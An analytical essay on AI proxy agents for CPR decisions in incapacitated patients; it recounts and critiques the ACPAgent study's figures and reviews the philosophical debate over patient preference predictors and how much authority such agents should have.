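ACPAgent adds a person's own answers to a language model's prompt. It let people do what Mr Dunne might have done while he was well. They told it what mattered to them, saw what it recommended about CPR, and corrected it. Kellie Sim, Kenny Choo and colleagues in Singapore built it for the study in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, and 15 people tried it. The participants said they agreed with 65 of its 75 recommendations (86.7%), but they had made the same choice in only 56 cases before seeing what it recommended. The published decisions suggest that the agent mostly repeated whatever each person had chosen last time.

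The team used the prototype to get people talking about what role, if any, they would give such a system. The paper appeared at CHI 2026, a leading conference on human–computer interaction, and received an Honorable Mention, which put it in the top 5% of over 6,000 submissions, according to NUS's *ACM CHI 2026*.

### The people and the scenarios

The team recruited participants through social media posters aimed at people who had a life-limiting illness or had seen one in their family. The participants were aged 41 to 68, and most had a university degree. Six had been seriously ill themselves. Six could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them, so the group included some of the people for whom an agent would matter most.

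Each person attended one of four workshops, in a group of three or four. They watched a two-minute video about advance care planning and read a sheet about CPR, which listed possible harms such as broken ribs and severe brain injury. Then they worked through five scenarios in the same order, imagining themselves as a patient with cancer:

1. The patient collapses at home with a treatable infection and recovers quickly. If their heart had stopped that night, staff would have attempted CPR by default.
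2. The cancer has spread and doctors can no longer cure it. The patient feels mostly well and probably has one to two years to live.
3. A last round of chemotherapy has left the patient bedbound, in manageable pain and in need of help with washing.
4. The patient has moved to a nursing home. They are fairly comfortable but frail, and money is tight.
5. After a possible stroke, the patient drifts in and out of consciousness with weeks to live. Distant relatives disagree about what to do.

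In the second, third and fourth scenarios, a doctor or nurse asks the patient directly about CPR, so a real hospital would not need a proxy. The fifth is closest to Mr Dunne's situation, because the patient can no longer answer reliably and a decision is still needed.

### One round of "training"

Participants first described their preferences on a form. They picked the daily activities that mattered to them, such as spending time with loved ones, and chose from seven goals of care, such as avoiding suffering or prolonging life. They also rated, on two scales from 1 to 10, how they would balance a longer life against pain and against cost.

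In each round, participants read a scenario, chose whether to have CPR and wrote down their reason. They then pressed a button to see the agent's recommendation and its explanation. They said whether the recommendation matched what they would want, and could tell the agent what it had missed. They could also change their preferences before the next scenario.

The paper's screenshots show someone training the agent on the treatable infection scenario. The person refused CPR, saying that no doctor had brought it up. After seeing the agent's answer, they kept their decision, gave the same reason and asked the agent to take the scenario into account. The person may have misunderstood the scenario, which states that staff would have attempted CPR by default, whether or not a doctor had mentioned it.

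When a participant pressed the button, the software inserted their answers into a prompt template and sent it to GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. The prompt contained instructions to act as a personalised assistant for advance care planning and to address the user as "you", followed by the person's preferences and the new scenario. From the second round onwards, it also included their previous decision, the reason for it and their feedback.

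"Training" therefore changed only the prompt, not GPT-4o itself. The template described the model as having "long-term memory", but the researchers explained to participants that the software supplied only the most recent round. A comment from the first round would be missing by the third unless the person had repeated it or changed a preference to reflect it.

### A value the user had not entered

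The paper's appendix gives an example of one user's inputs and the answer ACPAgent produced from them. The answer includes "preserving independence" among the user's key values, although the inputs don't list it. The phrase appears in the prompt template as one of three examples of goals of care, along with avoiding burden and spending time with family.

GPT-4o could have inferred the value from something else the user entered, but the identical wording makes the template the more likely source. If so, a phrase the developers wrote as an illustration became part of the agent's account of what a person cares about. One example cannot show how often this happened in the workshops. Running the same inputs through a template with different examples would test this explanation. If the agent then named one of the new examples as a key value, the template would be the cause.

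An invented value like this is hard to notice because most people do care about their independence, and a user reading a fluent explanation may not remember exactly which boxes they ticked earlier. Mr Dunne's daughter would find it even harder to notice, because she would not have seen him fill in the form.

### What the 86.7% counts

The paper lists each participant's choice next to the agent's recommendation. The figures below come from recounting those 75 pairs. The last column is a baseline, the number of choices that would have matched if the agent had given everyone the most common answer to that scenario.

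| Scenario | Participants who chose CPR | Participants for whom the agent recommended CPR | Agent matched the participant's choice | Most common answer matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Treatable infection | 12 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Incurable cancer, feeling well | 8 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 12 | 8 |
| 3. Bedbound after chemotherapy | 3 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 8 | 12 |
| 4. Nursing home, money tight | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 12 | 9 |
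| 5. Semi-conscious, weeks to live | 3 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 12 | 12 |
| All five | 32 of 75 | 39 of 75 | 56 (74.7%) | 53 (70.7%) |

The agent matched the choice participants had made on their own in 56 of 75 cases (74.7%) and contradicted it in the other 19. In 9 of those 19 cases, the participant read the agent's reasons and then said its recommendation fitted what they would want. The 86.7% figure includes those 9 cases, so it measures how often people accepted the agent's answer after reading its reasons.

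The second figure is fairer to compare with the 68% average for human proxies, because both measure how often a prediction matched an answer the person gave independently. Even so, the human proxies faced different questions, and 75 decisions is a small sample. If the decisions were independent, the 95% interval would be about 64% to 83%, but as in Thiha's study, the true uncertainty is wider. The 86.7% that NUS Medicine reports for an early prototype probably comes from this study. If so, it also includes the 9 answers that people accepted only after reading the reasons.

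The baseline matched 53 choices, only three fewer than the agent, so the agent made 19 errors to the baseline's 22, or about 14% fewer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent, because the baseline predicts 15 people's choices from those same people's most common answers. In the second scenario, where 8 people chose CPR and 7 refused, one different participant could have reversed the majority. A stricter baseline would predict each person's choice from the other 14 people's answers, tossing a coin when they were evenly split. On average it would match about 49 of 75, or 65%. The agent does better, but with so few people the gap could still be due to chance.

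The agent's 19 errors would also have led to unwanted CPR more often than to withholding CPR the participant had wanted. It recommended CPR in 13 of the 43 cases where the participant had refused it, and recommended against CPR in 6 of the 32 cases where the participant had wanted it.

### The agent usually repeated the last answer

The table shows that in the fourth and fifth scenarios, the agent recommended CPR to as many people as had chosen it one scenario earlier, which is a clue to how it arrived at its recommendations. Three participants chose CPR in the third scenario, and the agent recommended it to three in the fourth. Six chose it in the fourth, and the agent recommended it to six in the fifth.

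From the second scenario onwards, the agent made 60 recommendations, and 57 of them repeated the participant's choice from the previous scenario. Participants changed their answer between scenarios 17 times. The agent correctly predicted 2 of these changes and recommended the person's previous choice in the other 15 cases. Overall, its recommendations matched 44 of the 60 choices, one more than if it had simply repeated everyone's last answer.

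These counts don't prove that GPT-4o copied the previous decision, because someone with settled values may want the same thing in several scenarios, and four participants gave the same answer in all five. But settled values don't explain the 15 cases in which a person changed their answer when the circumstances changed and the agent repeated the old one. The most likely cause is the prompt, which included the last decision and an instruction to use it. Generating the 60 recommendations again without that decision in the prompt would show how well the agent can predict from values, ratings and the scenario.

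The first scenario is a small test of this kind because the agent had no earlier decision to repeat. The agent matched 12 of 15 choices, the same number it would have matched by always choosing CPR. Three participants had refused CPR, and the agent correctly predicted one of those refusals.

Participants could easily have mistaken repetition for understanding. A 58-year-old woman felt that the agent had captured her outlook on life, so that its later recommendations were "very aligned with what I choose". She had refused CPR in all five scenarios. The agent recommended CPR in the first and recommended against it in the other four. It would have made those four recommendations whether it understood her or was only repeating her last answer.

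A 54-year-old man chose CPR in all five scenarios, and the agent recommended it every time. He called the agent "just very agreeable" and said he would have learned more if it had challenged his answers or helped him break down the scenarios.

An agent that relies so heavily on the last answer could misrepresent Mr Dunne badly. Suppose he had last used it at 70, when he was fit, and said he would want CPR during a treatable infection. The agent might apply that answer to his pneumonia at 83, even though his health is now far worse. The mistake would be harder to recognise because he really did give that answer.

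### What people thought it had missed

In the 10 cases where participants still disagreed after reading the agent's reasons, they said it had overlooked important considerations, such as the family's feelings, the financial burden or realistic expectations of recovery. Two participants changed their preferences for the next round after disagreeing.

Family considerations are particularly hard to infer from a list of goals. One participant, a 45-year-old mother whose husband had died, chose CPR in four of the five scenarios even though she believed it was not very effective. She wanted her children to know that somebody had tried, so they would not feel guilty. Many people would refuse CPR to protect their family, but she chose it for that reason. In the third scenario, she chose CPR but the agent recommended against it. An agent would need a record of how she connected the goal to the treatment,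 which ticking the goal on a form does not provide.

Some of the mismatches may also have come more from the questions than from the agent. A 62-year-old woman wanted to know how much she would be suffering in each scenario and what her chances were. Without those details, she said, she would choose CPR "because I'm assuming I return to normal". She would refuse it if she expected to spend the rest of her life in intensive care with a tube. A 49-year-old man found it difficult to answer yes or no because he would want CPR under some conditions and not others. The study recorded a single choice from each of them, so an agent could match that choice without any information about the conditions behind it.

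### Did the agent find people's values or supply them?

The 9 cases in which people accepted the opposite of their own choice have two plausible explanations. One is that the agent helped them think. They may have answered quickly, then seen their stated values next to the decision and realised that the other answer suited them better. Good planning conversations, such as those in Becker's trial, can also change people's choices. There is little reason to consider a person's first answer more authentic than one they have thought about.

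Several participants described the experience this way. One said the exercise made her reflect. A 60-year-old woman, whose remark gave the paper its title, said that she didn't know how to speak for herself and that the bot had given her "words that describe what I'm feeling". But she had refused CPR in all five scenarios, and the agent had recommended against it each time. The agent helped her explain a decision she had already made, so her remark doesn't show what happened to people whose decisions it contradicted.

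The other explanation is that the agent supplied the values as well as the words. In Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, Choo warns that a person may adopt the model's phrasing and also a position that came from the model. The worked example shows how this could happen. If the agent tells someone that preserving independence is one of their key values, and that sounds right, they may accept a recommendation based on it without noticing that they never said this themselves.

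One participant's answers fit this explanation well. He was 51, had not heard of advance care planning and had never used AI tools. In the last three scenarios he chose no, yes and no. The agent recommended yes, no and yes, each time repeating his choice from the scenario before. According to the marks in the published table, he said each time that the agent's recommendation fitted what he would want, which accounts for three of the 9 changes. He probably found whatever reasons the agent gave him persuasive, though it is possible that all three of his choices were mistaken and the agent corrected them.

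The influence could also build up from one round to the next. Nine of the 15 participants changed at least one preference during the session, and the software put the new preferences into the next prompt. A 41-year-old woman who lowered her pain and cost ratings from 5 to 1 after the fourth scenario said, "I felt the bot was training me to do the ACP properly". The researchers link many of these changes to the dilemmas in the scenarios, and reading about a nursing home is a good reason to reconsider. But if the agent's explanation prompted a change, the next prompt would include the agent's own suggestion as the user's stated value, and the agent would then appear to have predicted the person more accurately.

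Choo cautions against treating the 86.7% as a measure of success. He told Asia Research News that high agreement can mean the system captured someone's values, but it can also reflect acquiescence (going along with a suggestion), automation bias (trusting an answer because a machine gave it) or an agreeable model.

A different experiment could help separate these explanations. After people had made their own choice, researchers could randomly assign half of them to read an argument for CPR and the other half an equally well-written argument against it. If both groups were about equally likely to say the argument fitted their values, their acceptance would reveal little about what they valued. Researchers could also ask everyone again a week later, without the agent. A change that lasted would be better evidence of a considered view than one that disappeared once the explanation was off the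 screen. ACPAgent's participants took part in a single session and moved on to a new scenario after each answer, so the study could not make either comparison.

### How much weight the study can bear

The researchers acknowledge that their scenarios were simple and may have steered people, particularly where the outcome was clearly poor. They suspect that presenting the agent as personalised made participants trust it more. Participants could not question the agent in conversation or edit its reasoning directly, so someone who noticed a value the agent had invented could only complain in the feedback and hope the next answer was better.

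Everyone saw the scenarios in the same order, so the study cannot separate what the agent learned from how difficult each scenario was. Varying the order between participants would have made it possible to separate them. If training had improved the agent, it should have matched more choices as the rounds went on, but it matched 12 in the first round and 12 in the last, with a drop to 8 in the middle. The results also depend on GPT-4o and one prompt, and a newer model might respond more to the circumstances and less to the last answer.

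All 15 participants could speak for themselves, and the study didn't have relatives or friends try to predict their choices, though the later experiment by Thiha's team did include human proxies. Choo argues that for a growing number of people, the realistic alternative to an AI agent is a stranger or no proxy at all. If so, an agent could be useful even if it were not as good as a well-informed relative. But a stranger who knew only what most people choose in each scenario would have matched roughly 50 of the 75 choices in this study, while ACPAgent, which had each person's values, ratings and previous answer, matched 56.

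## Is a correct prediction enough to respect a patient's wishes?

Some critics would object to an AI proxy agent even if it always matched the patient's own choice, because they think a proxy owes a patient more than the right answer. A proxy might owe him the choice he would have made, a choice based on his own reasons, or a choice by someone he authorised. A daughter who knows her father well can provide all three, so families rarely need to distinguish them. A predictor can get the choice right without basing it on his reasons or having his authorisation.

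### When the right answer comes from the wrong place

Imagine Mr Dunne would refuse CPR tonight. Years ago he sat with his brother, who was on a ventilator for three weeks, and decided that he would not die that way. He told his friend Frank but never his daughter, whom he later appointed as his proxy.

The ward doctor now has three answers about whether Mr Dunne would want CPR. A predictor built on survey data gives an 80% chance that he would refuse, because most men of his age and condition do. Frank also says he would refuse, and tells the story of the brother. Mr Dunne's daughter thinks he would want it, because he always talked about seeing his granddaughter grow up. The prediction is correct but isn't based on Mr Dunne's own reason. Frank knows both the choice and the reason but has no authority to decide, and the daughter has that authority but is wrong about what her father would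 want.

If only the choice matters, the doctor should follow the predictor or Frank. If authority comes first, she should follow the daughter, and Mr Dunne will get CPR he would have refused. In practice, the daughter would probably change her mind once she heard Frank's story. An 80% figure alone would be much less helpful to her, since she can't tell whether her father is one of the other 20%.

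*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that this decision is the right one. Accuracy tests address only the factual question, so even a perfect score would not settle whether the moral claim is true.

Whether people accept that claim depends partly on what they mean by autonomy. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, 2024) contrasts autonomy as sovereignty with autonomy as authenticity. Sovereignty means the patient himself takes in the information, weighs it and decides. Neither a prediction nor a relative's decision can give him that. Authenticity means the decision fits his preferences, so a more accurate predictor would help, except perhaps for patients with unusual preferences. Sovereignty is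 therefore a poor reason to prefer the daughter's guess to a machine's, unless Mr Dunne exercised it by choosing her.

### Evidence about other people

The philosophers Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin objected that the original, survey-based predictor uses the wrong kind of evidence. On the strictest version of this view, as Earp and colleagues describe it, a decision for Mr Dunne may draw only on reasons, values and evidence that he would have taken into account himself. He would have thought about his brother, but he would not have reasoned that he should refuse because other men of 83 do. O'Neil proposes the looser condition that the patient would see the evidence as properly connected to how he forms his preferences, or at least would not reject it.

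Sharadin calls such evidence "naked" statistical evidence. Courts face a similar problem. If 90% of the passengers in a railway carriage have no ticket, that is not enough to fine any particular passenger, because it shows nothing about what that passenger did.

But a hospital that lacks evidence has no equivalent to a court's acquittal, because the default of attempting CPR takes no account of Mr Dunne's values either. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler (2022) defended the predictor in *Autonomy-Based Criticisms of the Patient Preference Predictor*. According to Earp and colleagues, they argue that it helps most where nobody has another feasible way to learn the patient's preferences, for instance because he has no proxy. Where there is a family, they would use the predictor to supplement the family's judgment. Their argument seems right for an unrepresented patient, since ignoring population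 data would not produce any individual evidence. The objection is stronger when Frank is in the waiting room and the doctor relies on the prediction without consulting him.

Earp's team add that critics hold machines to a standard they don't apply to people. If Mr Dunne had told his daughter last month that he didn't want CPR, without saying why, nobody would accuse her of disrespect for reporting this without understanding his reasons. The example is a good answer to critics who say a predictor should appreciate a patient's reasons. It is a weaker defence of using population data, because the daughter would be repeating a decision her father had made, which a survey can't provide.

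### Marchegiani's dilemma

The personalised predictor was partly an answer to this objection, since it would work from the patient's own words and past decisions. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Beatrice Marchegiani argues that it would have to be accurate and also rest on evidence that expresses the patient's beliefs, values or commitments, not just facts about him such as his age. She concludes that the predictor is unnecessary if such evidence exists, because his family could read it themselves, and unhelpful otherwise, because its answer would be generic.

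She works through the dilemma using an invented patient, Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. Life support might save Alice, but she would be completely paralysed.

In one version, Alice had discussed a right-to-die case with a close friend a month earlier and said she could think of nothing worse than being in this condition. A model trained on her messages correctly predicts that she would refuse life support. The conversation is better evidence than the prediction because it shows that the remark was recent, serious and made to someone she trusted. Fine-tuning discards that context, so a joke can count for as much as a considered statement.

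In another version, her messages contain nothing relevant. The model still produces an answer from patterns in its original training, and her family have no way to tell that it isn't based on anything she wrote.

Marchegiani thinks conflicting evidence is the most realistic case. For most of her life Alice belonged to a church that teaches that withdrawing life support from paralysed people is a sin, and her messages often repeat this. Recently she told a friend that she had doubts, but she kept repeating the church's view to her family because she feared their judgment. Because that view appears more often in her messages, the model would probably predict that she wants to stay on life support. Training longer on the more important sources, as Earp's team suggested, wouldn't help here, because both views appear in private messages from the same period.

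This is a serious problem for fine-tuning, although Marchegiani inferred it from how training works and did not test a model. Alice's family could easily make the same mistake, since they heard only the old view.

### Searching instead of predicting

Marchegiani's alternative is a "Patient Preference Retriever", a search tool for the patient's own records. It would convert the doctor's question and every stored message into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. It would then return the messages that most closely match the question. The family and doctors would see Alice's exact words, sorted into statements for and against treatment, each with its date and a link to the source. They would then decide what the statements meant.

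The tool could miss something relevant or leave a family with contradictory quotations and no answer. Marchegiani regards the contradictions as useful information that a single prediction would hide. She concedes that the tool would intrude on privacy more than a predictor would. A search for Alice's views on life support might reveal an affair to her husband, or expose what a friend told her in confidence. An outsider bound by confidentiality could screen the results first, though that would take time.

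Searching also requires interpretation. Marchegiani's sample output lists Alice's registration as an organ donor among the signs that she might not have wanted life-sustaining treatment, and "My faith is a big part of who I am" among the signs that she might have. Neither mentions life support. Sorting them this way relies on assumptions about what donors and believers usually want, which is the kind of reasoning Marchegiani objects to in predictors. The family can at least see the quotation and disagree with the label.

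### Weak evidence

Many patients' records will fall between the dilemma's two extremes, with no clear statement but several weak hints. Say that 37% of people in Mr Dunne's position would refuse CPR, and that his emails contain five remarks, about dreading dependence, hating hospitals and so on, each twice as common among people who refuse. One such remark raises the chance that he would refuse from 37% to 54%. If the five are independent, together they give

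odds of refusal = (0.37 / 0.63) × 2⁵ ≈ 18.8,

or a probability of about 95%. His daughter could read all five remarks and still not know how much they add up to. A model that combined them correctly would be useful, and its answer would not be generic.

However, remarks in one man's emails are seldom independent. Five complaints about the same hospital stay are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. The factor of two also has to come from data about other people, because Mr Dunne's emails don't show how strongly hating hospitals predicts refusing CPR. Individual evidence therefore depends on population evidence more than either side of this debate tends to admit. This weakens both Marchegiani's dilemma and the claim that a personalised predictor escapes the original objection.

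Earp and colleagues published their 2026 defence a month before Marchegiani's paper appeared, so it doesn't answer her directly. They mainly argue that relatives also rely on old memories and are often wrong, so a predictor used alongside the people who already help to decide only has to improve on the relatives' judgment. That standard is fair when a model has real evidence about the patient. It gives little protection to the version of Alice whose messages contain nothing relevant, because her family may trust a generic answer more than they should if they think it came from her.

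Earp's team also hope that a model could cite a dated email as its reason. Marchegiani points out that fine-tuning spreads the patient's text through the model's weights, and that no reliable method can trace an answer back to a particular message. A trustworthy quotation would therefore require searching the original records, and the two proposals would then start to merge. A system could find the relevant passages, estimate what they imply, and show the family both the passages and the estimate.

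### What would a correct prediction predict?

Schwan asked whether a predictor should aim at the choice the patient would actually make or the choice that best fits his values. Earp and colleagues prefer the second, because the patient's actual choice may be driven by irrational fear, weakness of will or a passing mood. For example, they would not withhold intravenous drugs from an unconscious patient who had always refused them out of a morbid fear of needles.

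CPR is a harder case than the needle example. Mr Dunne's refusal comes from watching his brother die on a ventilator. One person might call that a fear and another a considered view based on experience. While he had capacity, his doctor would have had to accept the refusal either way.

Aiming to predict a patient's deeper values also makes a predictor harder to test, because the accuracy studies compare predictions with the answers people give. If a developer can defend a prediction that differs from the patient's answer as truer to those values, these studies cannot show that the system is wrong. The developer would need to say in advance how to recognise deeper values, for example by asking people whether they still endorse their first answer after time to reflect.

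### Answers given for the purpose

Marchegiani's argument is mainly about material that people wrote for purposes other than guiding their treatment. ACPAgent, some proposed versions of the personalised predictor, and the system in Thiha's study instead use people's answers to questions about treatment. People know what these answers are for, the answers are dated, and no one has to guess whether they were meant seriously.

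Marchegiani criticises Earp's team for relying on the study that personalised a language model with interviews. The researchers put the interview transcript into the prompt without fine-tuning the model, and she notes that years of messages would probably not fit into a prompt. A few dozen answers to medical dilemmas would fit easily, so her criticism does not apply to systems like ACPAgent. The interview study may be better evidence for such systems than for the predictor that Earp's team wanted to support.

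His daughter could still read the answers herself, and she would hardly need a model if one of them concerned pneumonia in advanced dementia. Otherwise, she or a model would have to extend his answers to the new situation. Thiha's agent was more accurate than the proxies, which is some evidence that a model can do this better than she can, but ACPAgent mostly repeated people's last answer. Researchers could test whether a model does better by giving one group of proxies the patient's answers and another group the model's prediction, then comparing their accuracy.

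### Choosing instead of being predicted

Funer and Hempeler rank even a very accurate prediction below any wish that the patient deliberately expressed in advance. One reason is that an explicit statement is usually better evidence. They also follow the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock in treating an advance directive as an act as well as evidence of what someone wants, so it would take priority even if it were not the better evidence. Similarly, a solicitor who could predict with 95% accuracy to whom a man would leave his house could not treat that prediction as a will.

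Marco Annoni makes a similar argument against personalised predictors. He says that respecting autonomy means following preferences that the patient expressed through a specific act of self-determination. In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) accept, in passages that Funer and Hempeler quote, that respecting autonomy takes more than satisfying preferences. But they think respect comes in degrees, and that a decision based on the patient's own recorded words comes closer to respecting autonomy than one based on demographics. This modest claim fits Mr Dunne's case, where acting on Frank's story would respect him more than acting on the survey, and a signed refusal would be better than either.

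Funer and Hempeler want developers to put at least as much effort into helping people make these decisions while they still can. One tool they describe tells a person what share of similar people would choose CPR if the chance of surviving to leave hospital were above 30%. A personalised predictor could go further and draft a set of wishes for the person to accept or change. The person's approval would give the draft an authority that a prediction lacks. Funer and Hempeler warn that such tools can also nudge people towards particular choices. Approval alone may not be enough, since ACPAgent's participants accepted nine recommendations that went against their own earlier choice.

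Earp and colleagues reply that health services have promoted advance care planning for decades with limited success. They cite a research summary by Morrison, Meier and Arnold (2021), which found no evidence that planning influences end-of-life treatment decisions or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Funer and Hempeler accept that some patients will always arrive without instructions, and they would allow predictors for these patients. The two groups still disagree, largely about where to spend money and effort.

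In *Personalised patient preference predictors, being-towards-death, and human autonomy*, Daus (2025) raises a different worry, that predictors could make these decisions too easy. He draws on Kierkegaard and Heidegger, who thought that people live better when they face the fact that death is certain, may come at any time and ends everything they care about. Daus thinks this attitude, which Heidegger called "being-towards-death", helps people see which projects and relationships really matter to them, and so makes them more autonomous while they are alive. Writing an advance directive encourages this attitude, and so does deciding for a dying parent. If patients can tick a box to have a model predict their wishes, and relatives can rely on the prediction instead of working through the decision themselves, both lose an occasion to think about death.

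Daus offers no data on whether people who write directives do live more in line with their values. His objection applies best to a predictor that works from old emails without asking the patient anything, and much less to an agent like ACPAgent, which had people imagine themselves getting sicker through five scenarios. The benefit he describes for relatives has to be weighed against the guilt and stress that many proxies report. It would also be hard to justify giving Mr Dunne the wrong treatment because making the decision was good for his daughter.

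### Patients who want their family to decide

Some patients care more about who decides than about the decision. Suppose Mr Dunne had said, "Let my daughter decide, even if she gets it wrong." If a doctor overruled her because of a correct prediction of what he would have chosen, he would get the CPR decision he would have made, but the doctor would have overridden his choice to let her decide. How much leeway he meant to give her would still need to be settled, but he clearly wanted her involved.

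According to a figure Earp and colleagues cite from Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler, 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that proxies often don't know what patients want. That is enough to matter for policy, although Earp's team call it a small proportion. A rule that put a predictor above the family for everyone would go against the wishes of about one patient in five.

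People may also mind how others work out their wishes. Mainz points out that a patient might strongly object to an algorithm inferring his preferences from his demographic group. Earp and colleagues accept that he might object just as strongly to one that uses his social media posts, and suggest that a personalised predictor could also estimate his preferences about how his wishes are predicted. But if Mr Dunne objected to any prediction of his wishes, using a predictor to find that out would already go against them.

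The better solution is to ask the patient beforehand whether he wants a predictor, which material it may use and how much weight it should have against his daughter's view. For cases where nobody asked, Earp's team listed four options in 2024 without taking a position: a relative could give permission, the system could use only public material, the hospital could go ahead without consent, or it could do without a prediction. In their 2026 paper, they say a predictor should at first be used only to support decisions, and only with explicit consent from the patient or a proxy for each type of data.

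That is a sensible precaution, but it excludes unrepresented patients who never gave consent, because they have no proxy to consent for them. Defenders of predictors expect these patients to benefit most. A survey-based estimate alone would be less intrusive, since it needs little beyond the information the hospital already has, but Mr Dunne might reject that method as well.

### What critics and the public say

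*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reviews the arguments in 16 publications found in a September 2024 search. Supporters of these predictors mostly expect more accurate decisions, less strain on relatives and better use of resources. The review found more arguments against predictors than for them. Critics fear that predictors will reinforce biases in medical data, and that machines cannot engage with the reasons behind a patient's preferences. They also worry about privacy, unexplained recommendations and less human care.

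The larger number of objections doesn't show that the case against is stronger. Half of the publications were commentaries, and ten of the 16 appeared in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, where authors often respond to one another. The search also predates Marchegiani's dilemma and most of the tests of language models.

Surveys have found more support for predictors. In a 2016 study by Wendler and colleagues, summarised by Refolo and colleagues, 78.9% of 1,169 people supported using a predictor if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% opposed it. Supporters hoped to receive treatment that matched their preferences or to spare their relatives some of the burden. Of the 26 experienced proxies whom Howard and colleagues interviewed, 21 were in favour, though the study's subtitle, *Good Idea, but I Should Decide How They Are Used*, suggests that they wanted to control how predictors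 were used. Some worried that hospitals might use predictors to limit expensive treatment. The German doctors whom Benzinger and colleagues surveyed were more doubtful and feared that decisions would lose their individuality and humanity.

People seem much less willing to let an AI system make the decision itself. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, about 20 members of patient and family advisory councils rated AI making treatment decisions on its own at an average of 1.38 out of 5. The group was small and highly educated. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 50% of respondents distrusted a computer to make medical decisions, 23% trusted one, and 71% thought the doctor should be responsible for decisions involving AI. Both studies asked about medical AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence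 about a system that the patient has instructed.

Wendler's team found support in their survey for a predictor based on what similar people want. That support may not carry over to newer systems, because someone who welcomes such a predictor might still refuse to let a language model read his emails.

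## How much should the agent be allowed to decide?

An AI proxy agent's role could range from helping Mr Dunne work out his wishes while he is well to deciding whether he gets CPR. The evidence so far best supports a role in between, in which the agent presents his wishes and a person decides about CPR before his heart stops. This works well if someone who knows him can check the agent's account, but the patients who most need an agent have no one who knows them and can do this.

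### Human control and machine autonomy

Shneiderman argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that human control and automation are separate dimensions, and that designers should often aim for a high level of both. A camera, for example, can set the focus and exposure by itself while the photographer still decides what to photograph. Engineers had long treated automation as a single scale, on which more automation meant less human control. The best-known version, which Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, has ten levels. At the lowest level the computer offers no help, halfway up it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at the highest it decides everything and ignores the human.

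He makes exceptions for devices such as airbags and implanted defibrillators, which have to act before anybody could approve it. Careful design and extensive testing have to make up for the missing control. He also warns against too much automation and too much human control, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls over-automation and over-control. In a case of over-automation, the designers of an automatic flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX believed it could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots had no training in how to override it. Over-control is also dangerous, because people can make fatal mistakes that a machine would have prevented.

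The framework fits an agent for CPR decisions less well. A photographer controls the camera and also cares how the picture turns out. Once Mr Dunne has lost capacity, his only control is through the instructions he gave and the corrections he made earlier, while his daughter and his doctor have control tonight. A single axis for human control cannot show both. If his daughter can overrule the agent whenever she likes, human control is high, but she may use it to discard what her father said. If nobody can overrule the agent, his instructions still stand, but nobody can correct any mistake the agent makes in applying them. Control and autonomy can therefore both be high without the patient getting what he wanted.

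### The roles people imagined

After the training rounds, participants in the ACPAgent study discussed what they would want such a system to do. The researchers grouped their comments into four roles and placed the roles on Shneiderman's two axes. They then proposed a fifth role, the advocate, which they placed somewhere in the middle.

| Role | Human control | Agent autonomy | What the agent may do | Who decides about CPR |
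| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elicitor of values | High | Low | Ask questions and draw out priorities | The patient, or whoever later reads his answers |
| Educational tool | Low | Low | Run practice scenarios that have no effect on care | Nobody, since it is only practice |
| Legal proxy | Low | High | Decide for the patient and uphold his wishes against others | The agent |
| Proxy with sign-off | High | High | Recommend a decision | A named person, who approves or rejects it |
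| Advocate | Medium | Medium | Present and argue for the patient's wishes | The doctor, with any family or human proxy |

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, participants most often pictured the agent as either a decision aid or a proxy, but many moved between roles as they talked. The study didn't ask them to vote, so it is better evidence about the reasons for each role than about how popular each role is.

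The case for an elicitor is that everyone else's later decisions depend on what the patient managed to express. One participant wanted it to ask, "What if you were suffering in that condition?" But an elicitor doesn't interpret the answers, so if Mr Dunne's don't cover pneumonia with dementia, someone else has to work out what they imply. Some participants also expected it to tell them things that nobody knows, such as how much pain they would feel or how long their savings would last.

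More errors are tolerable in an educational tool, because its answers don't go to a doctor. Several participants with ageing parents wanted one to help them start a conversation. A 47-year-old woman who interprets for her mother at medical appointments hoped it would let her mother record her own wishes, so that she herself would not feel guilty about choosing wrongly. But a 67-year-old man, who knew of Taiwan's nurse-led planning, doubted that software could replace a trained person's guidance. Practising with the tool also doesn't help a patient who never tells anyone what he learned.

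People wanted a legal proxy mainly because they distrusted the alternatives. The 62-year-old woman who had asked how much she would suffer said an agent was sometimes better than relatives who "want you to live no matter what", and that she would also choose it over a doctor. Another participant thought that wishes expressed with a clear mind should prevail over the family's emotions. A legal proxy could also settle disputes like the fifth scenario, where distant relatives disagree. However, nobody could correct its mistakes before they took effect, and ACPAgent contradicted people's own choices in a quarter of cases. The agent would also need legal recognition. Even people who usually agree with an agent may not want it to decide. One man agreed with ACPAgent in four of the five scenarios but said that "the bot cannot make" so painful a decision.

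Requiring human sign-off keeps a person responsible for the decision. One participant described an agent that gives an unemotional suggestion before a human decides. This arrangement is attractive if the human is good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but much less so if they approve everything or trust only their own opinion.

The researchers favour the advocate role and think it could be feasible within five to ten years. The best case for it comes from a participant whose mother had told him she wanted a quiet death. In the panic of her last hours, he told the doctor something else. An advocate could have shown the doctor her wish at that moment, and the doctor could have asked him about it.

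An advocate and a proxy whose decisions need sign-off differ less than their places on the axes suggest, since a person decides in both cases. The main difference is that a doctor signing off is asked whether she approves a decision, which encourages her to say yes. A doctor who hears from an advocate gets one side of the case, and she still has to ask what the daughter thinks and what CPR could achieve.

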